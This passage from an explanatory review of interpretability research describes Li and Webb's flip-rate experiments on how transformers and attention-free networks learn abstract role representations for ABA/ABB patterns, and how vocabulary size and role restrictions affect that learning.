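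Zhang and McCoy also showed that several standard ways of interpreting networks follow from this structure, including the method of replacing internal vectors that Yang and colleagues used. If a vector is a sum of parts, one for each pairing of an item with its role, researchers can replace one part without changing the others. Zhang and McCoy built versions of these methods directly from the formula, and they worked about as well as the usual ones. The test lists used the same 20 numbers as the training lists, so the near-perfect score is evidence only about how the networks store familiar symbols.

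### The flip rate

None of these studies of pretrained models shows what in the training led to the circuits. Li and Webb trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on five-token prompts. Each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished one, as in "iac ilege iac ks ixe", where the answer is ks. They drew new tokens for every prompt.

Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of test prompts for which the network switches to the other pattern's answer when they edit its internal vector. They edit the vector at the last token of the complete example, which has role A in ABA and role B in ABB. To find the edit, they averaged the vector at that token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the averages reflects the change of role. They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average and added the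 ABB average. If the network now answered ixe, the prompt had flipped. The flip rate also counts ABB prompts changed in the opposite direction.

The flip rate measures how often a model switches to the other answer when its internal vectors are changed but the input is not. A model with a general representation of the role should switch. Li and Webb added the same vector whatever the tokens were, so the model can switch reliably only if it represents the role in much the same way for all the tokens. The flip rate is unrelated to the vocabulary flip that T5 failed, which changes the symbols in the input and tests whether the model keeps giving correct answers, as it should if it has the rule.

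| What varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% |
| | 100 tokens | 5% |
| | 500 to 10,000 tokens | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules | 5% |
| | 10 rules | 95% |
| Training examples, with 10,000 tokens | 200 examples | near 0% |
| | 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| Tokens that appear in only one role | None | 98% |
| | All | near 0% |

The vocabulary result is the most informative because the networks with 50 and 100 tokens had also learned the task. Li and Webb took the measurement when accuracy on new prompts first reached 95%. The networks trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts altogether, so their low flip rate adds little evidence. The comparison of two rules with ten is also harder to interpret because the ten rules are patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCBA, while the two rules are patterns of three.

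Memorising prompts can't explain the small-vocabulary networks' success, because fifty tokens allow about 11 million prompts and training included only 2 million. Li and Webb think these networks relied on simple statistics about the tokens, but they didn't identify the method. A flip rate of 0% means that a shared role vector at that one token did not control the answer, but the network might still have compared the tokens in some equally general way at another position.

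When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate in the small-vocabulary networks rose sharply. Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a network with 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with half a million weights took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% by then. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical method. Zhou and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why extra verbs helped on SCAN.

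These networks developed the symbol abstraction heads found in Llama, but not its symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they gradually rotated the vectors at the final position until the correct token was where the output layer reads from. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads develop only when a model must handle many possible rules and more uncertainty about which one applies.

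Varied data had a similar effect in a second task, based on Feng and Steinhardt's work. A network read sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, and had to give the attribute of the person named last, here "tall". Li and Webb swapped the binding identifiers and counted how often the network gave the other person's attribute. This happened 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger ones. When each token appeared only as a person or only as an attribute in training, the rate fell from 100% to 44%.

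### Reversing the roles

Li and Webb's experiments with restricted roles come closest so far to repeating the vocabulary flip. For example, the letters a to j might appear only in role A during training, and k to t only in role B, so that "a k a" is an ABA example and "a k k" is an ABB example. A network can then tell the patterns apart without comparing letters, because a last letter from a to j always means ABA. At test, the two sets exchange roles, so "k a k" is ABA even though its last letter comes from the set that meant ABB in training.

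Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on this task when tokens could take either role in training, but failed the reversed test when every token had a fixed role. With a much larger vocabulary and no other change, networks passed the reversed test even with fixed roles.

The small alphabet probably contributed to T5's failure on its reversed test, which used 20 letters. This also fits Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem, in which the error shrinks as each symbol becomes rarer. But comparing T5 with these networks doesn't prove it, because they differed in other ways. T5 was pretrained and then trained on 8,000 examples, while these networks started from random weights and had 5 million. T5 had to label a whole string, and its letters predicted the label. These networks had to choose one of two tokens, and the restriction concerned a token's place in the pattern. A larger alphabet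 might not have helped T5 if it still had only 8,000 examples.

A network could also pass the reversed test by choosing whichever token in the unfinished pair belongs to the same set as the last token of the example. Given "k a k", followed by "m c", it would correctly choose m because k and m are both in the set k to t, without comparing the letters themselves. With 10,000 tokens, it would have to store the set of every one, so comparing tokens directly seems easier. Examples with both letters from one set, such as "a c a", would show which method the network uses.

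The relation between the flip rate and success on this test is also unclear. Li and Webb don't state the vocabulary size for the fall from 98% to near 0%. It was probably 100 tokens, since their measurements over the course of training show the same fall at that size. But elsewhere they report a flip rate of 5% for 100 tokens, which conflicts with the 98% for unrestricted tokens. The gap could come from the larger number of training prompts in the role experiments, or from a later measurement, since the flip rate rises late in small-vocabulary networks. The direction of the effect is clear, but the two figures aren't comparable. It is also unclear whether the large-vocabulary networks that passed the reversed test had high flip rates when every token had a fixed role.

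### Success without attention

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it represent variables, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. One version had separate weights for each position outside the attention heads. Another used the same vector as the query, key and value, which attention normally computes separately. Both had flip rates of 100%. A third version, which replaced the dot product in attention with a small learned network, reached about 90%.

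They then trained a network without attention, which joined all the token vectors into one long vector and passed it through fully connected layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. It also failed the reversed test with 100 tokens and passed with 10,000. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

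This result doesn't contradict the proof that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols, because the proof concerns symbols whose weights training never corrected, and every test token in this experiment had occurred in training. With 5 million prompts, four different tokens in each and a vocabulary of 10,000, the average token appeared in about 2,000 prompts. The reversed test used role-shifted symbols, whose vectors training had adjusted many times.

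The networks also encode their input differently. The proof assumes a separate input unit for each symbol in each position, whereas Li and Webb's network uses one embedding table for all positions. Its fully connected layers therefore receive YY as two copies of one vector, and YZ as two different vectors. Swapping Y and Z in only the second position, as the proof does, would no longer leave the network's training unchanged.

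The vectors in this table also have only 64 components, so at most 64 of them can be at right angles to one another. The vectors for 10,000 tokens therefore have to overlap, as the letters' codes did when Brugiapaglia and colleagues saw partial generalisation.

The results therefore show that a network can develop general role vectors without attention, but they do not show that architecture is unimportant. The shared table is part of the architecture, and it supplies the consistent treatment of symbols that the networks in the proof lack. The output layer reuses the same table, which may make copying easier. Li and Webb could test how much this helps by withholding a few hundred of the 10,000 tokens from training and using them in the test. Both kinds of network would then have to copy a token that had never been a correct answer, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues found difficult even for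 transformers.
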